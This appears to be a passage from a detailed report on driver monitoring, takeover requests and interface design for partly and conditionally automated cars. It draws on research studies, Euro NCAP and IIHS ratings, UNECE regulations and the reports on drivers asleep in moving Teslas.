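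Mütze prefers a limit of 2 seconds for Level 2 systems. He cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, who filmed people's everyday driving and found that glances of more than 2 seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those people were steering by hand, and a car that keeps its lane removes some of the danger of looking away. But a driver can still miss a silent failure, and a warning after 5 seconds comes too late for a driver who needed to act after 3. The main drawback of a 2-second limit would be more warnings, many of them for harmless glances. A carmaker could lessen this problem by making the first signal very quiet and by applying the strict limit only when there is traffic nearby.

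The UN's vehicle-rules forum has turned both EU requirements into UN regulations that other countries can apply. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* and *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* record that all 35 voting countries supported each regulation.

### What the safety ratings reward

Carmakers also design for the organisations that rate their cars. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, began awarding points for direct driver monitoring in 2023. It set out what the car should recognise:

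| Driver's state | Sign |
|---|---|
| Long distraction | Looks away for 3 seconds or more |
| Repeated short distraction | Looks away for 10 seconds in total within 30 |
| Microsleep | Closes her eyes for 1 to 2 seconds |
| Sleep | Keeps her eyes closed for 3 seconds or more |
| Unresponsive | Keeps her eyes closed for 6 seconds, or does not look back within 3 seconds of a warning |

The second row works much like an attention buffer, and the 3-second limit is stricter than UNECE's 5-second limit. Euro NCAP's 2026 rules give driver monitoring more weight in the overall rating. Cars earn extra credit for tracking the driver's eyes and head continuously and for adapting their other safety systems to the driver's state.

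Euro NCAP also grades Level 2 systems separately. In 2020, it took the lower of two scores, one for how well the car assisted the driver and one for how well it kept the driver engaged, and added a score for what the car did in an emergency. Tesla's Model 3 earned 87 out of 100 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for emergencies. Its total was 36 + 95 = 131, so the 87 didn't affect the total. This was a good rule because a maker couldn't compensate for weak monitoring by making the car drive better, which would have given the driver even more reason to stop watching.

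IIHS published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. To earn the top rating, "good", a car has to monitor the driver's eyes and hands. It must warn the driver in at least two ways, such as by sight and sound, within 15 seconds, and add a third kind of warning or start slowing down within 20 seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, the car has to slow down, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. This lockout follows a single failure to respond, whereas UNECE's minimum allows a second. IIHS also requires the driver to start or confirm every lane change. Of the 14 systems it tested, none rated good, one rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor.

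The IIHS time limits are more lenient than UNECE's for early warnings but stricter for the steps that follow. A team that wants to sell one design everywhere could use the stricter limit for each step.

### Whether reminders and lockouts change behaviour

Reminders reliably change the behavior that the sensor measures. In the IIHS trial, Tesla drivers got better at nudging the wheel in time but no better at watching the road.

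A camera makes this trick useless, but drivers can still learn how long they may look down and how briefly they need to look up. Designers can make such habits less rewarding by counting the total time spent looking at the road and by asking for a longer look after each successive warning. They should also test over weeks, because a one-hour experiment is too short for drivers to learn the timing of a warning.

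There is little evidence on whether lockouts make drivers more attentive. In an IIHS survey published in 2022, about 40% of regular users of Autopilot and of General Motors' Super Cruise said the system had at some point switched off and couldn't be turned back on. Lockouts are therefore common among these users, but the survey can't show whether they drove more attentively afterwards. A fall in the number of lockouts wouldn't prove much either, since drivers can learn to do just enough to avoid them. A proper test would randomly assign drivers to cars with or without a lockout and compare where they look over several months.

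In 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had on US roads, to get Autopilot drivers to pay attention, according to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026). The company changed the software to give stronger and more frequent reminders. The following April, the federal road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was good enough, partly because crashes had continued. Some crashes would have happened under any system, and the recall had no comparison group, so the continued crashes alone can't show how much the new reminders helped.

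### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

In an experiment published in 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable but imperfect self-driving car on a test track for about half an hour. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Then an obstacle appeared, either a stationary car or a large bag, and the automation did not react. Twenty-one drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. Telling people beforehand about the system's limits and their duties did not prevent this.

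Many of those who crashed had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. A perfect gaze tracker would have rated them attentive throughout. Victor's team concluded that drivers have to understand that they must act, and looking at the road and holding the wheel don't ensure that understanding. The test took place on a closed track, where people may reasonably assume that someone has made things safe, so the share who fail to intervene could well be lower on public roads. It is still strong evidence that drivers can pass the sensors' attention checks and fail to intervene.

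UNECE concedes that monitoring can't directly assess this kind of disengagement, but the regulation requires some check on drivers who have given no input for a long time, such as confirming that they are not drowsy. The draft that went to a vote in November 2026 would add an assessment of changes in gaze direction, according to GlobalAutoRegs. That could help a little, because people who are lost in thought tend to stare ahead and check their mirrors less. But a calm driver on an empty motorway may do the same, so the signal will produce false alarms unless the software also accounts for how much there is to look at.

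### Whose faces the software reads well

Driver-monitoring cameras don't work equally well for everyone. For the ALFIE project, researchers at the company Catalink tested six drowsiness detectors, five publicly available and one their own, on about 2,000 images from three driving datasets. Half the images showed alert drivers and half showed drowsy ones. Five people labelled each driver's apparent ethnicity and gender, and whether the driver had glasses or a beard. The researchers ran every detector twice, once on the full image and once on the face alone, which gave 12 sets of results.

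Ethnicity made the largest difference. On a standard performance scale from 0 to 100, the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups ranged from 27 to 42 points, and the detectors most often performed poorly for African and Middle Eastern drivers. A shortage of examples can't fully explain this, because the Middle Eastern group was among the largest in the test. Glasses lowered performance in 9 of the 12 sets of results, and beards raised it in 9. Since a beard isn't a sign of alertness, the beard result suggests that the models had picked up accidental patterns in their training images.

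One detector missed 31% of drowsy women but only 15% of drowsy men, and the drivers it missed would get no warning. This difference was not visible in its overall accuracy. The researchers also found that the two detectors with the smallest average gaps performed close to chance, so a requirement for equal performance must also set a minimum level.

These results don't show how carmakers' own systems perform. The models were research software judging still images, whereas a car's system can follow the eyelids over time, as PERCLOS does, using a camera in a known position with its own lighting. But the audit gives outsiders a reason to ask carmakers for the same breakdown. Euro NCAP's test conditions already include variations in skin tone, age, eyelid opening, glasses and facial hair. A design team's requirement should cover such variations too, for instance by stating that the system must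 miss no more than 5% of long eye closures in any group tested. The 5% figure is illustrative, but the limit must apply to each group separately.

### What the camera may keep

A camera that watches the driver's face for hours could also record her passengers, moods and phone calls. EU law therefore requires drowsiness and distraction warning systems to work as a closed loop. These systems may not record continuously or keep more data than they need, and they must delete the data immediately after processing and give no one else access to it. UNECE Regulation 171 also requires carmakers to explain to buyers how their Level 2 systems handle privacy.

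The worry has some basis. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private images and videos from customers' car cameras among themselves, though most of the material it described came from outward-facing cameras.

Privacy can conflict with tracing, the condition that someone must be able to answer for what the car does. After a crash, investigators need to know where the driver was looking and whether the car warned her. A car can meet most of this need without storing images of her face. It could keep a rolling record of the last minute that contains only her gaze direction, her hand position and the warnings given, and save it only if there is a crash. To check whether the software had read her eyes correctly, investigators would also need the images from at least a few seconds before the impact, and the driver should know before she buys the car whether it saves them.

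### Drivers asleep in moving Teslas

In 2026 NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seats of moving Teslas, 17 of them posted that year. Popa reports that NBC also counted 13 citations issued to drivers in California. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system drives. "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away," he said.

Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi sent the US transportation secretary five questions on 9 September and asked for answers by the end of the month. One was whether the federal regulator had checked that Tesla's safeguards work when the cabin camera can't see the driver properly. Popa reports that some owners deliberately fool driver monitors. UNECE requires manufacturers to take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse, and after so many videos, this kind of misuse is foreseeable.

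Tesla says that its systems "require active driver supervision and are not autonomous driving systems", as quoted in Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*. The company has also said that drivers must be fully attentive with their hands on the wheel, according to Claims Journal, and it did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the letter. Many owners say that the car lets them keep their hands off the wheel for long periods. If they are right, the car doesn't enforce the condition Tesla relies on when it holds the driver responsible.

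The videos are hard to interpret. Carscoops notes that it is unclear whether one of them shows "Full Self-Driving" or the simpler Autopilot, and that current versions of Full Self-Driving are supposed to detect an unresponsive driver and stop the car. A short clip may also end before the car reacts. Even under Regulation 171, a car doesn't have to begin stopping until 18 seconds after the driver closes her eyes. Investigators would need the whole drive, the software version and the record of warnings to determine whether the monitor failed or was slow to respond.

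European drivers have little more information. Before the Dutch approval, Tesla drove 1.6 million kilometres in Europe over 18 months, and the Dutch authority checked more than 400 requirements. Drivers must also complete a tutorial and pass a quiz. But Popa reports that the assessment has been confidential since 2024, at Tesla's request. Connected Automated Driving's *ETSC urges EU Member States to take a precautionary approach* notes that the authority describes warnings and a temporary lockout based on the driver's attention, and that ETSC has asked the authority how the monitoring works. A good first step would be for Tesla to publish the detection and false-alarm rates for different groups of drivers, which it could do without revealing how to defeat the system.

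Krishnamoorthi also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. The automation would hold the lane for a tired driver, who may drift out of it within seconds when steering by hand. But it would also take away the steering that was helping to keep her awake, and leave her to catch failures that the car doesn't warn her about when she is least able to. Similarly, a lockout that switches off the car's steering as a penalty for drowsiness puts the driver in more immediate danger. It would be safer for the car to keep steering while it directs her to the nearest place to stop, to stop by itself if she no longer responds, and to prevent drivers it has already found to be drowsy from turning on the automation.

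## Handing control back in time

A car that drives itself on the motorway will eventually reach its exit, run into heavy rain or develop a fault. A Level 3 car then issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume driving within a limited time. The driver may have spent the last half hour watching a film. Designers have to decide how much time to allow between the request and the moment the automation reaches its limit, which researchers call the time budget.

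### From the signal to a steady car

From outside, taking over looks like a single movement, but it involves at least seven steps.

| The driver… | What can delay her | How a researcher can tell |
|---|---|---|
| notices the signal | A small icon, loud music | Her eyes leave the film |
| looks up | A half-written message | Her gaze reaches the road |
| moves her hands and feet | A phone in her hand, a seat pushed back | Sensors in the wheel and pedals |
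| understands the scene | Heavy traffic, a long time without looking | Mirror checks, and what she can describe afterwards |
| chooses what to do | Several possible ways out | Only indirectly, from what she does next |
| acts | Little room to brake or steer | Firm braking or steering |
| steadies the car | A sharp swerve, steering help that vanishes | Lane position and speed over the following seconds |

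*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which combines the results of 129 studies, describes a similar sequence that ends when the driver acts. The steps overlap, since the driver can look up while still putting down her phone. Moving the arms often takes the longest. In a separate experiment, Bo Zhang found that people took longer to bring their arms back to the driving position than to perceive and process the request.

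The time a driver has to take over depends on why the automation has to stop. A planned handover, such as one before a motorway exit, can start minutes ahead because the route is already set. An urgent handover starts when the car has only just detected a problem, such as roadworks missing from its map. In a silent failure, the car issues no takeover request, so the driver has to spot the hazard herself before she can begin the other steps.

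### Why the first touch of the wheel proves little

Most experiments time the driver until she first brakes, steers or presses a button. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) distinguishes this takeover time from takeover quality, which is how well she drives once she has control. A driver can grab the wheel by reflex before she knows what is in front of her. A short takeover time can also be a bad sign, because people react fastest when they have almost run out of time.

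Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, judged takeovers in a simulator by response speed, the drivers' own experience and safety. They tested how well situation awareness and spare capacity (roughly, the mental effort a driver has left over) predicted each result. Drivers with better awareness responded faster, especially in their reflexive responses, while spare capacity better predicted overall takeover quality. These relationships come from a statistical model, so they don't prove that freeing up a driver's mind would improve her takeover, but they suggest that measuring only speed would miss much of what makes a takeover go well.

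Several measures of quality are more informative than the first touch:

- **Shortest time to collision.** This shows how narrowly the driver avoided a crash, though it works only when there is something to hit.
- **Peak acceleration.** Hard braking and sharp steering suggest that she was short of time or understanding.
- **Checks before a lane change.** A driver who hasn't looked in the mirror and over her shoulder can't know that the lane is free.
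- **Distance from a good path.** The team compares her route with one that an attentive driver would take.
- **Failures to respond.** Zhang and colleagues note that studies leave people who never react out of the average, which makes it look better than it should.

Peak acceleration needs a small calculation, because tyres share their grip between braking and steering:

total acceleration = √(braking² + sideways acceleration²)

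A driver who brakes at 5 m/s² while swerving at 4 m/s² reaches a combined acceleration of 6.4 m/s². A dry road usually has enough grip for that, but a wet one may not.

### Five seconds or seven

A 2013 simulator experiment shows why the speed and quality of a takeover can diverge. In *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had 32 BMW employees ride in an automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task on a handheld tablet or a screen in the centre console. They told participants that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved aside, revealing an accident in the lane. The car then sounded a tone and showed an icon, either 5 or 7 seconds before it would have reached the accident. A second group drove manually and encountered the same accident without a warning. After exclusions, the researchers analysed 28 people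 from the automated group and 13 from the manual one.

| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration, driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds to take over braked about one second later than those given 5, which left them about one more second for the manoeuvre. The 5-second group checked their mirrors less and relied more on the brake. Three of them stopped completely without needing to or swerved onto the hard shoulder. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before moving into the middle lane. Gold and colleagues had left that lane empty, so drivers who didn't look could not hit a vehicle in their blind spot.

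The difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets was not statistically significant, and the groups were small (one of the manual groups had only five people). The experiment is better evidence that people coming back from a screen drive more roughly than people who have been driving all along, even when they have 7 seconds to take over.

Visual Expert, a consultant's website on human perception, objects that takeover experiments are generally too short for fatigue, boredom or complacency to set in, and this applies to those 14 minutes. But participants who believed the car was flawless were probably less watchful than many owners would be in their first week.

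### When nobody is in a hurry

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied routine handovers, with no obstacle threatening the driver. In a simulated car at 70 mph, 26 drivers read a newspaper or watched the automation until the car prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Reading made their responses slower and more variable.

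The driver who took 25.7 seconds had no reason to hurry, so that figure doesn't show how long he or she needed. Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between being able to take over quickly and being motivated to. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seat. Eriksson warned that giving drivers only 7 seconds in a routine handover could make them swerve or brake harshly, creating a danger where none had existed. His participants also received a prompt every 30 to 45 seconds, far more often than a real driver would, so people at the end of a long motorway trip might take longer.

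### Averages and the slowest drivers

Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how changing one condition within the same experiment affected takeover time. An asterisk marks results from five or fewer studies.

| Change | Effect on average takeover time |
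|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with nothing in the hands | +0.29 s |
| A request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| The driver's second takeover instead of her first | −1.00 s |
| A sound, instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 s |

The result for phones is among the most useful for designers, although the size of the effect is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues combined all the studies in one model, holding a device added only about 0.56 seconds to the time drivers took to take over. At 130 km/h, a car travels 20 metres in that time, or 48 metres under the higher estimate. Either way, it would be safer to let drivers watch or read on a fixed screen, which the car can switch off when they have to take over.

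Averages across studies can mislead about silent failures, in which the automation fails without asking the driver to take over. Within the same experiment, drivers took over faster when they received a request. Across studies, however, mean takeover time was 2.75 seconds with a request and 2.40 seconds without one. The experiments without a request more often involved Level 2 driving, in which people were already supposed to be watching the road. The averages also leave out drivers who never notice a silent failure, because they have no takeover time.

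There is much less evidence about sleepy drivers and real roads. Many of the 129 studies didn't record how drowsy people were, and only five used a real car. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) cites an analysis by Francesca Favarò and colleagues of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which took between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Those times are reassuringly short, but the people at the wheel were probably test drivers, who are paid to watch the road.

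Safety depends on the slowest responses more than on the average. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. (The figures are illustrative.) The share of drivers who have not yet responded is:

- after 5 seconds, 9.4%
- after 7 seconds, 2.1%
- after 10 seconds, 0.3%

If steering around the obstacle takes 3 seconds, a driver with a 10-second budget has to respond within 7, and about one in fifty will respond too late. These figures don't cover sleeping drivers. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set a safe time budget, partly for this reason.

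### What Regulation 157 requires

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive in a motorway lane at up to 130 km/h while the driver does something else. The car must keep driving safely after it issues a takeover request and stop if the driver doesn't respond, so safety doesn't depend on the driver taking over within a particular time.

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
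| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a wheel, adds a sound or a vibration, and suspends films and other activities on its own screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the request and adds a signal the driver can feel |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts to stop with its hazard lights on, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s² |
| Standstill | Switches the system off until the next engine start |

For a planned event, the request must come early enough for the car to stop beforehand even if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The driver may not get the 10 seconds after a severe failure, because the car may then begin to stop at once and may no longer be able to meet the other requirements.

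To end a takeover request, the driver must do more than touch the wheel. The car must also confirm from her gaze or head movements that she is attentive. It can skip this check if she firmly overrides it by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. If she stamps on the brake with her hands still on a laptop, the car brakes but keeps steering. It may also weaken or block an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision. This could protect a motorcyclist from a driver who swerves without looking, if the sensors have detected the motorcyclist.

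Between takeover requests, the car must keep checking that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs of this, such as a blink or a deliberate movement, from the last 30 seconds. If they are missing, it warns her and issues a takeover request within 15 seconds. A driver who fell asleep just after giving those signs could travel for 30 seconds before the warning, another 15 before the request and another 10 before the car began to brake. Braking from 130 km/h at 4 m/s² would take 9 more seconds. By the time the car stopped, she would have been asleep for 64 seconds and travelled about 2.1 kilometres. This is tolerable only because the car is supposed to handle everything during that time, including a queue of stationary traffic.

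The car also has to log each request, the reason for it and how the driver took over. Investigators could learn from this log whether a driver responded, but the recorded times only have to be accurate to within a second, which is too coarse to distinguish reliably between the two groups in Gold's experiment.

These details come from the 2023 text, and a supplement went to a vote in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The broader regulation for automated driving systems that UNECE adopted that month should take effect at the end of January 2027. Only objections from more than a fifth of the countries would stop it, according to a United Nations notice (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, a guide to the new framework by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the car will have to check whether the person is ready before handing over control, and stop safely if the person doesn't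 respond.

### 130 km/h against 150 metres

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres every second. At that speed, Regulation 157 requires the car's sensors to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead.

| Time after the request | Distance travelled | Compared with a 150 m sensor range |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 144 m | 6 m left |
| 7 s | 253 m | 103 m too far |
| 10 s | 361 m | 211 m too far |

If the sensors pick up a stationary car at 150 metres, the driver has just over 4 seconds before impact. With an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, she would first brake or steer with 52 metres left, or about 1.4 seconds. No carmaker could responsibly leave the obstacle to her. The automation has to brake, and its stopping distance is:

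stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

At 5 m/s², the braking rate used in the regulation to set the sensor range, the car needs 130 metres to stop. That leaves 20 metres, or about half a second, for the software to react. At 4 m/s² the car needs 163 metres and would hit the obstacle. On a wet road the car may not be able to brake even at 5 m/s², so it must slow down when its grip or its view gets worse.

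Sensors with the minimum range therefore can't support a 10-second request. To give the driver 10 seconds before reaching an obstacle, the car would have to issue the request 361 metres away. If it then had to stop without her, at 4 m/s², the distance would rise to 524 metres. A map can give that much warning of a motorway exit, but for a fresh accident the car would need a message from other vehicles or the road operator, or much better sensors.

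### Ways to make a handover safer

An earlier warning is the simplest improvement to a planned handover. In an experiment by Ioannis Politis and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues cite, the car counted down from 60 seconds, and drivers took over after 19.8 seconds on average. They used the extra time, as designers should want them to. *Adaptive Time Budgets* argues that a fixed budget, such as the 10 seconds Mercedes gave its drivers, will be too short for some people and needlessly long for others. The first point is stronger, because a long budget inconveniences a quick driver very little if she can take over as soon as she is ready. A car should therefore adapt mainly by giving more time to a driver who has a phone in her hand or heavy traffic around her.

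In a staged handover, the car could first ask the driver to put things away and look up, then to hold the wheel, and only then to steer. Regulation 157 allows the car to fade out some of its steering support afterwards, but forbids it to switch automatically to another system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. That seems right, because a driver who has just taken over needs to know whether the car is still steering. In Gold's simulator, the automation switched off as soon as the driver steered or braked, which may have made the manoeuvres rougher. Staging suits planned handovers best, since an urgent one leaves no time for three separate instructions.

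The driver also needs to know why she is taking over, as the driving assessors in Bazilinskyy's study did. Regulation 157 requires only the picture of hands on a wheel and leaves any explanation to the carmaker. A message such as "Roadworks, left lane closed" would tell her where to look. Zhang and colleagues found that signals indicating the direction of a hazard did not shorten the average takeover time, but they note that such signals could still improve what drivers do next.

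None of these measures helps a driver who doesn't respond, so the ability to stop without her has to come first. Stopping is also dangerous, as the stationary Honda in San Antonio showed. Regulation 157 allows systems to operate above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes while coming to a stop, for example to reach the hard shoulder. Slower systems may stop where they are. Even the 10-second wait can be too short for a routine handover. If a car at 70 mph began braking at 4 m/s² as soon as permitted, it would stop 17.8 seconds after the takeover request. The slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took nearly 8 seconds longer than that to take the wheel.

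## Showing the driver what the car is doing and what it cannot do

Whether a driver catches a silent failure in time depends partly on what she already knows about the car at that moment.

| What she needs to know | What can happen if she doesn't |
|---|---|
| Which mode is active | She waits for the car to follow a bend, but it has stopped steering |
| What the car has detected | She expects it to slow for a motorcyclist it has missed |
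| What it will do next | She notices a lane change only after it has begun |
| Where its limits lie | She relies on it to brake for a stationary vehicle at a speed where it won't |

UNECE Regulation 171 requires Level 2 cars to provide most of this information. The car must show whether the system is active or on standby, and report manoeuvres, failures, and any limit that it detects it has reached or is approaching. It does not have to show the road users it has detected.

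Limits are the hardest of the four to display, because a car can show only those it can detect. The maker has to document any others and convince the approval authority that the system is still safe. The driver must learn about these from the manual or from experience. Ford's limit in San Antonio was easier to display because it depended on the car's own speed. The car could have shown a symbol whenever it was going too fast to brake for stationary vehicles, although drivers who saw it on every trip might have stopped noticing it. NTSB (2026) found that overreliance also contributed to a fatal crash in Philadelphia eight days after the one in San Antonio, when another car using BlueCruise failed to stop for stationary vehicles.

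### How mode confusion happens

Mode confusion means being wrong about which mode the car is in, or not knowing that a mode exists. It can develop in a few seconds, as in this invented case:

1. A Level 2 car is steering at 100 km/h. The driver taps the brake because the lorry ahead looks close.
2. The tap switches the system off. A green symbol turns grey, but she is watching the lorry.
3. She lifts her foot. The road is straight, so for a moment the car behaves much as before.
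4. The road bends and the car goes straight on.

The time she has left follows from the shape of the bend:

sideways drift ≈ (distance travelled)² ÷ (2 × radius of the bend)

If the bend has a radius of 500 metres and the car has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, it leaves the lane after 30 metres, or 1.1 seconds. That is less than the 1.5 seconds Horrey and Wickens's drivers needed after a short glance away.

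On real roads, drivers have switched the automation off by accident and not noticed. Kim (2024), in *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles*, reports that three of the 16 drivers in the Gothenburg trial accidentally switched Level 2 off when they braked. Some drivers didn't realise the mode had changed, although the display showed it. Wilson and colleagues (2020), in *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, observed 21 people using a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many disengaged the automation by accident, and some then believed the car was still driving. One driver missed the change even though the car had also sounded a signal. *Is partially automated driving a bad idea*, an on-road study of Tesla's Autopilot, also found that drivers were mistaken about which mode the car was in.

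Owners rarely think they are confused about which mode the car is in. In an online survey reported in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues asked Level 2 drivers whether they always knew that the car was in partially automated mode. Their average answer was 4.42 out of 5. Experienced owners may well be less confused than newcomers in a trial, but a driver who is confused without realising it would give the same confident answer.

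### Rules that a better display cannot fix

Kim argues that some confusion comes from the rules for switching modes, and that no display can fully make up for those rules. When Level 3 ended in the Gothenburg car, the driver had to do everything by hand, but some drivers had expected to return to Level 2, which they had used before. In an online survey for the same thesis, respondents had different expectations about which functions stay on after a driver intervenes, and none dominated.

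Regulation 171 makes such expectations hard to form, because the consequences differ from one control to another.

| What the driver does | What happens to the assistance |
|---|---|
| Brakes harder than the car | Speed control stops and stays off until she takes a separate action |
| Accelerates harder than the car | Speed control gives way, then resumes |
| Steers | Steering assistance gives way, but the system may stay active |

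After the driver brakes, one make of car may keep steering but stop controlling its speed, while another might switch both off. A single rule for every control would be easier to learn, but if any touch of the brake switched everything off, nobody would be steering when the driver's hands were in her lap. UNECE suggests that carmakers could keep the steering assistance on then. A team could make this its rule and sound a distinct tone whenever the driver has to take over the steering or the speed.

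### Screens, sounds, vibration and speech

| Channel | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol or picture on a screen | Things that stay true for a while, such as the mode | She has to look away from the road to see it |
| Tone | Getting her attention quickly | It explains little, and frequent tones are annoying |
| Vibration or a tug on the seat belt | Reaching her when she is looking elsewhere | It explains even less |
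| Speech | Naming an event or a reason | It is slow, and it competes with conversation |

The steering wheel can carry information too, through the forces that shared control uses.

Combining channels helps when each adds something different. In Gothenburg, five drivers said a gentle tightening of the seat belt helped them realise they had to take back control. Three others said the display looked clearly different in manual driving and in Level 3. Adding a tone to a small change of symbol is less promising, as Wilson's driver showed, because a driver may hear the tone and still not know what it means.

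A more basic limit of speech is that it takes time. In a simulator experiment, Kim used a short tone followed by the phrases "merging vehicle detected" and "we are slowing down". Together these take about 3.6 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels about 100 metres. Speech therefore suits events that the car can predict. Kim started the messages four seconds before the other vehicle began to merge, assuming that the car could detect that vehicle's indicator or receive a radio message from it.

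### Saying what the car does or why

A car that brakes by itself can announce the action ("The car is braking") or the reason for it ("Obstacle ahead"). Jeamin Koo and colleagues compared these messages in a 2015 simulator study. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

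Telling the driver why the car is braking is probably more useful than telling her that it is braking, because the reason concerns the road and she can already feel the braking. She can also check the reason against what she sees. If a Level 2 car reports an obstacle and she sees none, she learns that the car has misread the scene.

Other experiments support giving drivers more information, at least for increasing trust. Kim cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which people trusted the car more when a screen showed both the surrounding traffic and the planned manoeuvre than when it showed only the traffic. In another study, by Basantis and colleagues, back-seat passengers felt safer when a sound announced each manoeuvre than when they had only a screen.

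Kim's own experiment varied the content and the channel together. Twenty-two drivers supervised a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway as other vehicles merged in front. They drove once without a display and once with each of four versions of it. All four showed the traffic from above and announced merging vehicles. Two also announced how the car would respond, one on screen only and the other with speech as well.

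Drivers trusted the car most when it displayed and spoke both kinds of information. This version scored higher on trust than the two that left out the car's response (p = 0.029 and 0.025). If these p-values are unadjusted, neither meets the thesis's threshold of 0.005 for comparing pairs of displays. The effect of the displays on how risky the drive felt was just short of statistical significance.

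### When trust rises but readiness may not

The car in Kim's simulator never failed, so the drivers were right to trust it. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a motorcyclist missing from the display, or whether the calm voice would have made them less likely to look. A team testing such a display for a Level 2 car should include drives in which the software fails to detect someone.

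Some researchers count it as a success when drivers pay less attention to the road. In *Situational Awareness, Driver's Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance*, Petersen, Robert and colleagues (2019) gave drivers different amounts of information about the driving situation. Better-informed drivers trusted the car more and did better at a task unrelated to driving. That is a good result for a Level 3 car, but in a Level 2 car the same information could draw the driver's attention away from the road.

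Feedback from the car can also make people feel more in control when they are not driving. Schneider (2025), in *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities*, ran four experiments with first-time passengers of fully self-driving cars, using virtual reality, simulators and hidden human drivers. The cars communicated through light, sound, text, touch and augmented reality, which lays graphics over the view of the road. In the first three experiments, this feedback improved the passengers' experience, their feelings of safety and control, and their understanding of the car. In the fourth, the car had failures that were not dangerous, and explaining what was happening was no longer enough, so Schneider concludes that such situations need other approaches.

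These findings are useful for robotaxis, whose passengers only need to feel comfortable and know roughly what is going on. A Level 2 driver also has to catch the car's errors, and George and colleagues' results suggest that feeling more in control doesn't indicate that a driver is more prepared to do so.

Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest starting from what the people and the car are trying to achieve together. Each side has its own awareness of the situation, which is shared when they have the same information and distributed when they have different information that fits together. For example, the car may measure the distance to the next vehicle while the person remembers that rain makes driving riskier.

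They illustrate this with an invented story about a mother and her 15-year-old son in a robotaxi on a rainy day. The car tells them not to worry because it has never crashed, but this doesn't reassure the mother. She begins to trust it when a screen shows the vehicles around them and where each will probably go next. The son is learning to drive and wants to know why the taxi changes lanes, but the spoken explanations give his mother a headache, so she switches them to text.

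This is a framework, not an experiment, and the story assumes that the taxi can drive safely in the rain. It still helps to show how Level 2 differs. The mother can leave the detection of other vehicles to the taxi, but a supervising driver needs to know what the car has detected well enough to notice when it has missed something. A screen that shows every detected vehicle makes this possible only if the driver compares it with the road, which means looking away from the road. Graphics on the windscreen could reduce this problem, provided that they don't hide the motorcyclist.

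Too much information can also do harm. Kaufman and colleagues warn that the wrong information at the wrong time could overwhelm or confuse people, and some of the Gothenburg drivers worried that detailed displays would distract them. Kaufman later tested wrong explanations on 232 people in a simulated drive and found that the errors lowered their ratings of the car's driving ability, even though the driving was identical. This gives carmakers a reason to get explanations right, but a supervising driver may be right to lose some trust in the car if the wrong explanation comes from the same software that steers.

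### What drivers believe before they set off

Some drivers don't know which systems their car has. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,487 Americans whose cars, according to a published catalogue, came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as standard. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping.

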